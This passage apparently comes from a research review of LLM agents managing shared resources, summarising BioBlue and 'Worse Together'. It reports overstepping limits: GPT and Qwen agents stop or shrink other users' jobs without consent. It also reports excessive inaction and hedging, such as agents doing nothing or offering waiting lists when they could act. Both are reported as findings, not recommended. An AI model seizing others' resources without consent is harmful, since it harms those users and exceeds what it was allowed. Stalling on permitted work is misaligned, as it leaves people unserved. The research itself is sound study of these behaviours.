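Some agents keep gathering when the rules punish it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a quantity to keep near a target, as an animal does with its body temperature. Agents earned 1 point for each unit they added. If the quantity was more than 10 units above the target, they lost 10 points per step for every unit of the excess.

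Both models usually stayed close to the target for all 100 steps when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities they often kept both near their targets for a while and then drove one far too high. By step 99 of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units per step to a quantity that was 10,984 units above its target. It was told in writing that it had earned 325 points for that action and lost about 110,000.

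Each prompt contained everything the model had done so far, so a model trained to continue text may have been continuing its own pattern of rising numbers rather than trying to maximize without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention this possibility, and also that models may fall back on maximizing when they are unsure, but they did not test which explanation is right. If the first is correct, the description that influences the agent includes text it wrote itself, and short tests would miss the problem.

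The same models also differed when they harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed its regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. In another task, agents had to divide their effort between two goals but often put it all into one. An explicit hint to balance the two made this less common but didn't prevent it.

### Sharing among copies and among users

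When several agents run on the same model, identical descriptions can also lead them to underuse a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents read the same record of a resource and could together complete up to eight jobs. Groups run by the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents in a group also saw the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number.

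The experiment used the same set of prompts for shared and different numbers, but distributed them differently among the groups. The agents requested the resource almost equally often in both cases, but the distribution affected whether copies of one model made the same choice at the same time. Haiku agents made the same choice with or without numbers, so this remedy doesn't work for every model.

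*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more realistic sharing with models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. It compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The four settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. Teams did worse than the single agent in all four.

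In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers want more than the budget allows. With Opus 5, teams that could communicate achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Much of the trouble was inaction. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. All of the agents had the same tools and faced the same shortage, which is strong evidence that the model affects this behavior. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without them, so the agents that held back passed up something the rules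 rewarded. However, a Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's.

The clinic provides some of the strongest evidence that wording affects what agents do. An urgent patient can be seen the same day only if an agent moves a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested an alternative such as a waiting list. The researchers then told agents not to do either, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, although the calendar was just as full. These instructions gave the agents a procedure to follow, rather than only describing the same situation in a different tone.

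In the setting with group orders, agents often completed an order before reading another agent's message about what its user wanted. When the researchers added written rules against checking out early and overriding others, teams improved but remained well below the single agent. An agent can overlook a written rule, but in a separate test the researchers changed the software so that an agent couldn't check out until it had read its messages. When they reran failed orders with this change, 73.1% of the Opus 5 orders met the user's request, compared with 45.5% when rerun with no change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. The researchers tested the written rules on new orders rather than failed ones, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly.
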